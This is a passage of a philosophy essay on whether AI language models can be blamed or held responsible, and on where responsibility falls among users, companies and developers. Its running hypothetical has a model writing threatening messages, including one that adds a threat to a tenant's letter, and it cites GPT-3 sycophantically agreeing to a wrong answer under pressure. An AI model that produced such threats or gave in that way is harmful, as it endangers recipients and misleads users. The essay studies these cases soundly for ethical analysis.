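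Unlike Fischer and Ravizza's account, this one also doesn't require agents to be able to recognise moral reasons, so even psychopaths can be blameworthy, and it ignores the agent's history. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their goals and values, which makes robots like victims of manipulation. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless man is ruthless even if evil neuroscientists made him so. It may be unfair to punish him, but disapproval is still appropriate. By the same reasoning, Judith's blow could be cruel even though scientists implanted her desire to be violent, whereas Fischer and Ravizza deny that she is responsible for it.

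### What would blaming a model achieve?

Two of the same philosophers have also asked whether there is any point in blaming AI systems. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue in three steps that there is:

1. Blame has several valuable functions.
2. If blaming a certain kind of thing would still serve enough of those functions, we have some reason to blame it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
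3. Blaming AI systems would serve enough of them.

The table summarises their view of each function and applies it to the frightening messages.

| Function of blame | Does it survive when the target is an AI system? | In our case |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Probably not, since blame is unlikely to harm the system, and they doubt that harming the guilty is good anyway | The model loses nothing when the former partner condemns it |
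| Changing behaviour | Yes, if the system or its programmers can learn from blame | Developers retrain the model after complaints |
| Moral conversation | Partly, since people can discuss the system's conduct with each other | The former partner's friends discuss why the messages were wrong |
| Protest | Yes, since the target doesn't have to understand | She makes it clear that this treatment is unacceptable |
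| Signalling values | Yes, for the same reason | A friend who condemns the model shows that he is on her side |
| Managing relationships | Yes, since people can stop relying on the system | The ghostwriting service's other clients stop trusting it |

Altehenger and Menges doubted that current systems could take part in moral conversation, because the systems couldn't explain or justify their decisions. A model's written reasoning helps with this if it is faithful. But their main point doesn't depend on whether the systems can take part. We still discuss what slaveholders did, although they are dead and can't answer, and these discussions help us respond better to moral reasons.

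Premise 2 is hard to accept in this general form. Protest and signalling still apply because they require so little of the target. If a branch fell on a cyclist, her friends could show their solidarity by condemning the branch. Altehenger and Menges restrict their argument to systems that represent the world and act on goals, which excludes branches, but their description of protest and signalling doesn't explain why goals should matter. The slaveholder example doesn't help either, because the slaveholders were culpable when they acted, which is why it makes sense to protest against what they did.

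Altehenger and Menges say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is permissible, fitting and deserved, and they don't claim that every useful target of blame is blameworthy. They add that we normally avoid blaming the innocent because blame harms them, and that this concern carries less weight if blame can't harm an AI system. That is a fair point about whether we may blame a model. But if blame can't harm a model, it is harder to see how the model could deserve it, since on many views deserving blame means deserving something unwelcome. They also admit that blaming a model could distract people from the humans behind it.

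### The comparison with corporations

People blame companies as well as individuals, and Christian List argued in 2021 that AI systems could be responsible in a similar way. The comparison runs roughly like this:

1. An organised group, such as a company, can be an agent. It represents the world in its reports, has goals, and acts on them.
2. Such a group can be morally responsible if it has moral agency, knows enough about what it is doing and controls it.
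3. An AI system could meet the same conditions, because nothing about electronic hardware rules this out.
4. An AI system could therefore be morally responsible.

Philip Pettit, who has long argued that corporations can be held responsible, holds that to be fit to be held responsible, an agent must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, be able to judge what is at stake, and be able to act on that judgement. An agent that lacks one of these abilities altogether is exempt from blame, while one whose ability is only impaired may have an excuse. These conditions are close to receptivity and reactivity, so a model that passed Fischer and Ravizza's test would have a good claim to meet them.

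The comparison is weakest at premise 2. A company may meet the conditions only because it contains people who already do. If a court fines a ferry company for neglecting its safety checks, the managers can understand why, feel ashamed, and change the rules. A model contains no such people. List suggests that AI systems might need assets or insurance so that they or their legal representatives can pay fines and compensation. But an insurance policy can compensate the former partner without anything in the model registering that it wronged her.

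Altehenger and Menges deny that it matters whether an agent is made up of people. They point out that we also adjust our relationships with pets, for example by playing less with a dog that bites. This supports their claim about managing relationships, but few people think the dog is culpable. List's argument works better as a reply to the view that artefacts can never be responsible just because they are artefacts. It doesn't show whether any particular model has the abilities that a company gets from its staff.

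### Answering to blame

Victoria McGeer and Pettit hold that responsible agents must be responsive to other people's expectations as well as to reasons, and that responsiveness to expectations supports responsiveness to reasons. Suppose you keep interrupting a quiet colleague without noticing. Someone else at the table frowns at you, and you realise that your colleague hasn't finished a sentence all evening. You were able to recognise the reason to stop, but you needed another person's reaction to do so. Blaming an agent would make much less sense if it could never learn from being held to account in this way.

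Chat models respond to criticism readily, and often too readily. In Fleig-Goldstein's example, GPT-3 would correctly say that 3 + 3 is 6 but might apologise and agree that it is 7 if the user insisted. GPT-4 stood by the right answer. Fleig-Goldstein also cites research showing that dogs give their owners a guilty look when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong. A model's apology could be the same kind of appeasement.

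Researchers could test whether a model is responding to reasons or giving in to pressure by comparing how it reacts to fair and unfair criticism. In one conversation, the user reports that his sister says the frightening messages the model wrote would terrify the recipient. In a matched conversation, a playwright reports that his sister thinks nobody should write villains. A model that withdraws its text in nine out of ten runs of both conversations is giving in to pressure, while one that does so in nine out of ten runs of the first but only one out of ten of the second is responding to what the sister said.

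Correction of this second kind is part of answering to blame, since it shows that the model can see the reason once another person points it out. But in our case nobody is likely to object, because the user wants the messages and the former partner isn't there. The correction also usually ends with the conversation, so the next user who asks for threats may get them. A man with severe amnesia might apologise sincerely on Monday and repeat the offence on Tuesday. We would accept that he meant the apology, but we wouldn't say he had dealt with the complaint.

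Developers can make a longer-lasting change by using complaints about threatening messages to retrain the model until it stops producing them. This changes its behaviour, but retraining alters the weights whether or not the model would accept the complaints. Similarly, if a man's employer secretly gave him a drug that calmed his temper, he would treat his colleagues better without having responded to their complaints.

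Whether retraining counts as answering a complaint depends on how the change comes about. The fact that it changes the weights doesn't rule this out, since learning from criticism changes a person's brain too. Fleig-Goldstein mentions Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to criticise and revise its own replies according to written principles. Suppose developers gave the model the former partner's complaint, had it assess its own reply and write a better one, and then trained it on the result. If the model would have rejected an unfair complaint, its own judgement would help determine how it changed. That would be much closer to answering her than ordinary retraining is.

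### Commitment to a norm

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that a system can be accountable for breaking a norm only if it has a strong enough commitment to that norm. He tests for commitment by looking for meta-reflection, the capacity to keep performing as well as one's constraints allow when those constraints change. A constraint is any material fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a limited memory or a misleading sentence in the conversation. He excludes changes to the weights from the test, much as we judge an adult's commitments without asking how she would have turned out after a different childhood.

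Researchers could make the norm against helping people threaten others harder to follow by having the user flatter the model or bury his aim in a very long conversation. They could make it easier to follow by giving the model more time to reason. A model committed to the norm keeps refusing, as far as it can, under the harder conditions and follows the norm more reliably under the easier ones.

Commitments differ in strength. One system is more committed than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other:

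constraints that defeat the stronger ⊂ constraints that defeat the weaker

A model that only flattery defeats is more committed than one that both flattery and long conversations defeat. The definition doesn't rank two models if flattery defeats only one of them and long conversations defeat only the other.

The test also distinguishes a weak commitment from a commitment to a norm with exceptions. Two vegans might both eat meat when starving on a desert island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking that survival makes it acceptable. Training in self-control could change what the first does but not what the second does. Similarly, if a model writes threats at the end of a long conversation but refuses once it has reread the beginning, something was keeping it from acting on its commitment. If rereading makes no difference, the model may never have been committed to refusing such requests.

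Fleig-Goldstein then sorts failures by the kind of constraint behind them. The driving examples in the table are his, and the examples of models are invented.

| Constraint | Driver who misses a change in the speed limit | Model that writes threats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Another car was overtaking dangerously | The user had hidden the purpose well | Wrong, but not blameworthy |
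| Forgivable | Stress at work had distracted him | The model had the facts but didn't use the time it had to check them | Wrong and blameworthy |
| Competence-undermining | He was drunk, and went on to do it twice more | The model apologises each time and writes more threats | Wrong, but not accountable |

He suggests that the boundaries depend mainly on whether the agent could reasonably improve. Nobody can acquire a perfect memory, so some forgetting is excusable, but a driver can learn not to dwell on work after leaving the office. An agent that can't improve enough no longer counts as competent. Others may still have to restrain it, but not because it deserves to suffer.

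Fleig-Goldstein's account therefore excuses the most indifferent agents. On the account of Altehenger and colleagues, Travis is blameworthy because he cares only about profit. If he is also beyond reform, Fleig-Goldstein would have to call him incompetent, and so not to blame. The two accounts disagree in the same way about a copy of a model that someone has retrained to write threats for anyone and that criticism cannot change. Fleig-Goldstein admits that his account does not allow for a competent agent who is beyond redemption and still to blame, and he invites others to offer an account that does.

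His test may also be too easy to pass. He accepts that a stream flowing around a rock, or a toaster that orders its own bread, might count as having a very weak commitment, but he replies that weak commitments don't make anything responsible. The test then measures how committed a model is but doesn't specify how much commitment is enough for responsibility. He thinks society will have to decide that, as it decides when people may drive.

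### Degrees of responsibility

For Coates and Swenson, an agent is less responsible the more remote the nearest scenario in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason. They compare Marcia, the depressed friend who never came to the airport, with Thomas, who stayed at home because one of his favourite films was on. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if the film had been duller, while only something like a fire would have moved Marcia. Marcia is therefore less responsible and less blameworthy than Thomas.

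Remoteness means overall difference from what actually happened. Coates and Swenson say we can't measure it by counting facts. Suppose a climber falls from a cliff and dies. A scenario in which gravity briefly fails and lifts him to the top might share more facts with what happened than one in which he never slips, but it is still more remote. An extra blade of grass on a lawn, by contrast, makes a scenario hardly any more remote. Coates and Swenson also leave out anything that played no part in causing the action, such as Black's idle device.

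Two imaginary models, G and H, both write the frightening messages. Model G refuses if the user adds that his former partner lives alone with a young child. Model H refuses only if the user adds that he will set fire to her house that night. Each change adds one sentence, so counting sentences would make the two scenarios equally distant from the original.

We can instead measure distance by how rare the added fact is among real requests for frightening messages, counting a scenario only if the model refuses in most runs. Without that condition, a single chance refusal of the original request, which differs from what happened only in a random draw, would bring the distance close to zero for both models. If 1 in 5 requests mentions a young child and 1 in 10,000 mentions a fire, model H's nearest refusal is far more distant than model G's, so model H is less responsible for the messages.

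Rarity only roughly measures difference. An unusual house number, for example, would make a request rare but not very different. But by any reasonable measure, the fire should be a bigger difference than the child.

Receptivity also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson compare Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, who each rob a convenience store. Both would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive in this respect. But Alexandra is sensitive to fewer moral reasons and handles them in a less understandable way, which makes her less responsible. If current models are more coherent about threats to life than about religious freedom, they would be more responsible for ignoring threats to life than for ignoring religious freedom.

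The verdict on model H is uncomfortable because it seems to count being hard to move in a model's favor. Suppose Thomas has a brother who would abandon any friend for any film and would get off the couch only for a fire. The nearest case in which he responds to a reason is as remote as Marcia's, but most of us would blame him more than Thomas. Marcia finds it hard to act on the reason, while the brother doesn't care about it. On Altehenger and colleagues' account, his indifference makes him more blameworthy.

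Coates and Swenson consider a similar objection about racists who no longer see why they should treat everyone equally. If a racist dulled his own sensitivity through years of hateful thoughts he chose to entertain, they trace his responsibility back to those choices. If he didn't, they accept that he is somewhat less responsible, as a racist in the American South before the Civil War was less responsible than one living now. This reply does little to answer the objection for model H, which was trained by its developers to be as it is and made no earlier choices comparable to the racist's.

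To decide how much to blame model H, we would need to know why only a fire changes what it does. Fleig-Goldstein's test could help us find out. If model H starts refusing ordinary threats when researchers give it more time to reason or a shorter conversation, then something was making it hard for the model to act on the reason, and it has an excuse like Marcia's. If neither makes it refuse, model H is more like Thomas's brother, and the remoteness of the fire is a poor reason to blame it less.

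## Can a system respond to reasons and still be only a tool?

Some philosophers would call a model culpable if it responded to reasons well enough. Someone who thinks the model is a tool could reply, as Keshet does, that it isn't an agent. A more promising reply is to accept every result about responsiveness but deny that responsiveness is enough for blame. Some familiar beings seem to respond to reasons without being blameworthy for what they do.

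### Young children and animals

A three-year-old pulling a cat's tail may stop when her father says that it hurts the cat. A dog may leave a sandwich alone while its owner is in the room and eat it as soon as she leaves. We don't think the dog deserves blame as an adult would, nor does the child if she pulls the tail again. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, points out that we deal with children and animals by setting clear boundaries. When they do harm, we don't hold them responsible, or at least not legitimately, and we have to make peace with the harm in other ways.

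The child is a better example for the tool view than the dog. *Against Coercion* (2026) counts many animals as rational because they have aims, such as finding food, and try to achieve them, but it reserves reasons-responsiveness for beings that think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons. On that view, the dog may not respond to reasons at all, whereas the child stops because she is hurting the cat.

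Fischer and Ravizza can explain why the child isn't responsible. She recognises some moral reasons, but perhaps not in an understandable pattern, since she may see that pulling the cat's tail is unkind but not that shutting it in a cupboard is. She also hasn't yet come to see herself as a fair target of resentment, so the mechanism isn't fully her own. She is therefore not a counterexample to their theory, but she does show that a being can act on a moral reason without meeting the conditions for blame, and that is enough to support the tool view.

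The better models recognise far more moral reasons than a three-year-old and explain them much better. They are more like the child in ownership, because we have no good evidence that a model sees itself as a fair target of blame. But the child is learning to see herself that way, while scolding a chat model usually has no effect beyond the conversation. The comparison with children therefore depends mostly on ownership, and it would support the tool view much less if a model had the required beliefs about itself.

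Another way to defend the tool view is to compare models with animals. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that animals and people have purposes of their own because things matter to them. A machine has only derivative purposes, which come from the people who design or use it. If a computer runs a program to work out a payroll today and the same program to calculate pi tomorrow, its task has changed only because a person wants something different. Even a dog, which isn't culpable, has purposes of its own, and on this view a model does not.

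Taylor's example fits some of what a model does, since the same speech can be a scene in a thriller or a threat, depending on the user's purpose. It fits refusals less well, because a model that refuses works against its user's purpose. Dai answers that people wrote the principles behind such behaviour, so the purpose is still derivative. *Against Coercion* argues that a model has to track what its users want, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. But a system could follow other people's reasons without having any of its own, so the question doesn't refute Taylor's view.

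### Meaningful human control

Even if responding to reasons doesn't make a model responsible, it may help make a person responsible for what the model does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed this idea for autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under meaningful human control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. A person's presence isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

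Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from guidance control but enlarge the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of a process inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and propose two conditions for human control:

1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in the world. If either changed, its behaviour would change to match.
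2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may legitimately blame them for what it does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace responsiveness with tracking and ownership with tracing. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, according to which people know something only if they wouldn't have believed it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the animal. A model that refuses requests because they contain the word "frighten" fails in the same way.

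To apply tracking to our case, suppose the frightening messages came from the ghostwriting service. Its owner doesn't want it to write threats. The model kept arguing about style, so she told it never to question a client, and she has not checked what else the instruction does.

| Whose reasons | What would happen if they were different | Does the service track them? |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who wants to frighten his former partner | If he wanted to make her laugh, the model would write jokes | Yes |
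| The owner, who doesn't want to send threats | If she didn't mind threats, the model would write the same messages | No |
| The former partner, who doesn't want to be afraid | If she were an actor who had asked for the messages, the model would write the same ones | No |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human and relevant in the circumstances. They discuss a military commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons but not important moral ones, and she is clearly culpable. The user is in much the same position. The service does what he wants, he understands what it can write, and he knows that others would condemn him for it. This meets both conditions, so he has meaningful control over the messages.

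This helps the tool view less than it seems to. If the user had hired a human ghostwriter who wrote whatever he asked for, her letters would also have tracked his reasons and been traceable to him, but she would be to blame too. So a person can have meaningful control over an agent that is itself culpable. To distinguish the model from the ghostwriter, defenders of the tool view must still identify something the model lacks, such as ownership.

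### When nobody meets the tracing condition

Tracing is harder when no user meant harm. Suppose a client asks the service for a firm letter to a tenant who owes rent. The model adds that the client knows which school the tenant's children go to, and the service posts the letter before the client sees it. The engineers knew that the ghostwriter instruction stopped the model from objecting to threats, but they assumed the owner was responsible for the letters. The owner accepts responsibility for the letters, but she believed the model would never write a threat.

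Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap that arises when programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate it. The programmers understand the system and the commanders accept responsibility for it, but no one does both.

If the client had no reason to expect a threat, we may be able to trace responsibility to someone who designed or ran the service. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do. But a pilot can't inspect everything himself, so designers have to make such checks possible. If the ghostwriting service keeps its instructions to the model secret, its clients can't make the equivalent check.

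The owner could hire someone to read every letter, but that would help only if the reader had the time and knowledge to judge each one. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that models trained on human ratings produce moral language without any commitment to moral norms. Sarma adds that when professionals check AI output under pressure to meet targets, they start to work through criteria as the models do, and the system loses the only part that could be accountable. A reader who has to approve 400 letters an hour would be like the person with the button.

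The company can't blame chance either. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and must accept being held accountable for the result. Suppose a company knows that its model writes threats in 30 of every 1,000 runs of a request. Even if we learn little about the model from such a rare reply, we may learn a good deal about the company, because it chose to rely on a method with that failure rate.

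### Whose reasons should the system track?

The service tracked the user's reasons but not the owner's, so whether it met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons matter. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a 2022 restatement of the theory, refers to the reasons of a system's "designated controller(s)". But it would be strange if the company could bring the messages under meaningful control just by designating the user instead of the owner.

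*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) reviews several later proposals, including Veluwenkamp's view that systems should track only normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action, not the motives people happen to have. Kozlovski agrees that a self-driving car should refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet it is far from clear that the car should refuse.

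Siebert and colleagues would set moral limits for a system in advance. A car might have to keep off lawns except in emergencies, but ignore passengers' reasons for choosing a destination. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead rank reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. If Lucy wants to drive, her wish is a proximal reason, while safety is a more distal one. The car follows the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one, so it lets Lucy drive until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and then takes over.

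This ranking gives the right answer about the frightening messages if the user's wish is proximal and the norm against threats is distal. It does worse when a user wants help getting round a discriminatory housing policy. If the policy counts as a distal norm, the model has to refuse, which is the blind refusal that Pattison and colleagues criticise.

Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often don't determine a best choice, even for someone who knows all of them. A client who wants to end a long friendship could reasonably send a candid letter or a gentle one. The model could score each reason and pick the letter with the higher total, but the scores would be artificially precise. If it chose the candid letter, the client could say what was good about candour but not why the model chose it over gentleness, so he would find it hard to answer for the choice.

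*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* raises a more serious objection. If normative reasons are facts, they are the same facts for everyone. The former partner's fear counts against the messages for the user, the owner and the model alike, so we can't tell from a system's response to that fear which person is responsible for what the system does.

The commander's case makes this difficulty worse. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, her weapon fails the condition, although she is clearly culpable. If it means responding to motives, the weapon passes, but so does anything that serves a bad purpose efficiently. Tracking can show either that a system behaves well or that it does what someone wants, but under both definitions we need tracing to find the person responsible.

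### Building in responsiveness

Some researchers want to build systems that respond to reasons without claiming that the systems are responsible for anything. Faroldi's "Reasons-based artificial agents" makes one such proposal, and "Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE", by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, makes another. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues say they treat their system only "as if" it were a moral agent, without committing themselves to the view that it is one.

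GRACE wraps an existing AI system in other components. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, using explicit rules that link facts to actions, with some rules ranked above others. A decision-making module, which contains the original system, chooses the most useful action of a permitted kind. A guard blocks anything else. A moral advisor, who could be a person or a committee, corrects the system's mistakes and gives a reason for each correction.

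Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a therapy chatbot:

1. The moral module has a rule to protect private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the chatbot does nothing.
2. The advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule about this and ranks it above privacy.
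3. The patient sends the same message but asks the chatbot not to intervene. Another rule favours following patients' wishes, and nothing ranks either rule above the other. The moral module permits both actions, and the decision-making module chooses.
4. If it chooses to report the risk, the guard checks that it is about to call an emergency number.

At step 3, the moral module leaves an unresolved moral conflict to the part of the system that pursues the chatbot's other goals. Some designers might prefer to send such cases to a person, which is one option Kozlovski suggests.

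The ghostwriting service could use the same design. An advisor could add the rule that a recipient's fear is a reason not to write a message, and rank it above the client's wishes. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer could then read much of the pattern of reasons directly from the rules. But the system would still have to work out that a particular message would frighten someone, and a client who hid his purpose might deceive it as he might an ordinary model.

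Little evidence exists so far about how well GRACE works. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They still have to evaluate how much the moral rules reduce the system's usefulness, how reliably the system follows them, and how well it learns from real human advisors.

If it works, GRACE will be a good example of an agent-like tool. We could explain its refusals by the reasons in its rules, but if it wrote a threat because a rule was missing, we would ask why the advisor hadn't added one.

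### A weaker kind of responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes it much easier for an AI system to count as responsible. On this account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if:

1. the agent had control over the action;
2. the action caused the outcome;
3. the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by acting differently.

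Beckers treats any action by a current AI system as under the system's control if it results from the program working correctly. The invented model that complied with all nine harmful requests under the ghostwriter prompt meets this condition, because its software was working properly. Fischer and Ravizza would deny that it had guidance control, because it recognised none of the reasons to refuse. A chess program also controls its moves in Beckers's sense. The condition about belief is stricter, and Beckers represents an agent's beliefs as the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes.

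A model could be responsible in Beckers's sense and still be an agent-like tool, because Beckers, like Fischer and Ravizza, distinguishes being responsible from deserving blame. Beckers wants a definition that AI systems could use to make decisions, for instance to avoid becoming responsible for harm.

### Does blaming a model excuse people?

People may resist the idea of a culpable model because they expect companies to use it to avoid blame. One of Beckers's examples helps to answer this worry. Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and each bullet is fatal. Neither assassin could have prevented the death, but each is responsible for it, and the second assassin's responsibility doesn't halve the first's.

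Similarly, even if the model is culpable for the frightening messages, the user still asked for them to frighten someone, and the owner still told the model never to question a client. Dai also points out that a language model could be responsible at most for particular pieces of text, not for broader patterns of harm. People decided to sell a ghostwriter that never refuses, and they are responsible for that decision.

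Unlike blame, compensation is a fixed sum. If a court awards the former partner £10,000, whatever the user pays reduces what the company has to pay. People can easily make the mistake of thinking that blame is divided in the same way.

Responsibility shifts when another party affects what a person knows or controls. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects April's job application on the advice of a computer program. The program is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons for its advice. It is also accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes it is fair. He isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he couldn't have known about it. If the developers knew about the bias or should have found it, we can blame them instead. None of this depends on whether the program is culpable. If someone had shown Herbert evidence of the bias, blaming the program wouldn't have excused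 him.

The same is true of the letter to the tenant. Suppose the developer of the underlying model tested it carefully and could not have foreseen the threat about the children's school. The developer then has an excuse, whether the model is only a tool or a culpable agent. The owner lacks that excuse in either case, because she never checked what her instruction did.

People may still use a bad excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite concerns that relying on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility for their decisions. On their account, this also weakens human control, because tracing requires someone who understands that others may blame them. If talk of culpable models persuaded everyone at a company that only the model could be blamed, it would help to create a responsibility gap.

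### What if machines are never responsible?

Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame and argues that we would lose little as a result. On this view, our practices of praise and blame mainly aim to encourage responsible behaviour, which reduces harm, and to get people to repair the harm they have done. But blame often serves these aims badly. It may teach a driver to avoid fines without making him care about the people he could hurt.

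Gogoshin also uses an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota once blamed and fired assembly-line workers for mistakes, so workers hid small problems, and cars left the factory with several defects. The company later treated reports of problems as useful and looked for deeper causes, and its cars improved greatly. According to Waller, errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change.

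For AI, Gogoshin proposes that the people with a legitimate stake in a system take control before anyone deploys it. They would need to know what it does and how often it fails, and they would have to consent to its use. Their consent should depend on how much the system is needed and how far it serves the public interest. For the ghostwriting service, the stakeholders would presumably include the people who receive the letters, who now have no say.

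This approach is better suited to mistakes than to malice. Toyota's workers presumably wanted to build good cars, whereas the user wanted to frighten someone. Gogoshin rejects the idea that punishment is good in itself but agrees that people who do grave and malicious harm can't simply get away with it. Since the user is a person, the claim that machines are never responsible doesn't protect him.

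The former partner might still want whoever wrote the messages to be sorry, and a tool can't be sorry. Gogoshin accepts that this psychological gap may remain, but points out that human wrongdoers often leave one too, because nobody can demand genuine remorse. AI systems are also easier to reform than people. These are good reasons to think we could manage if models are never culpable, but they don't show that models can't be culpable.
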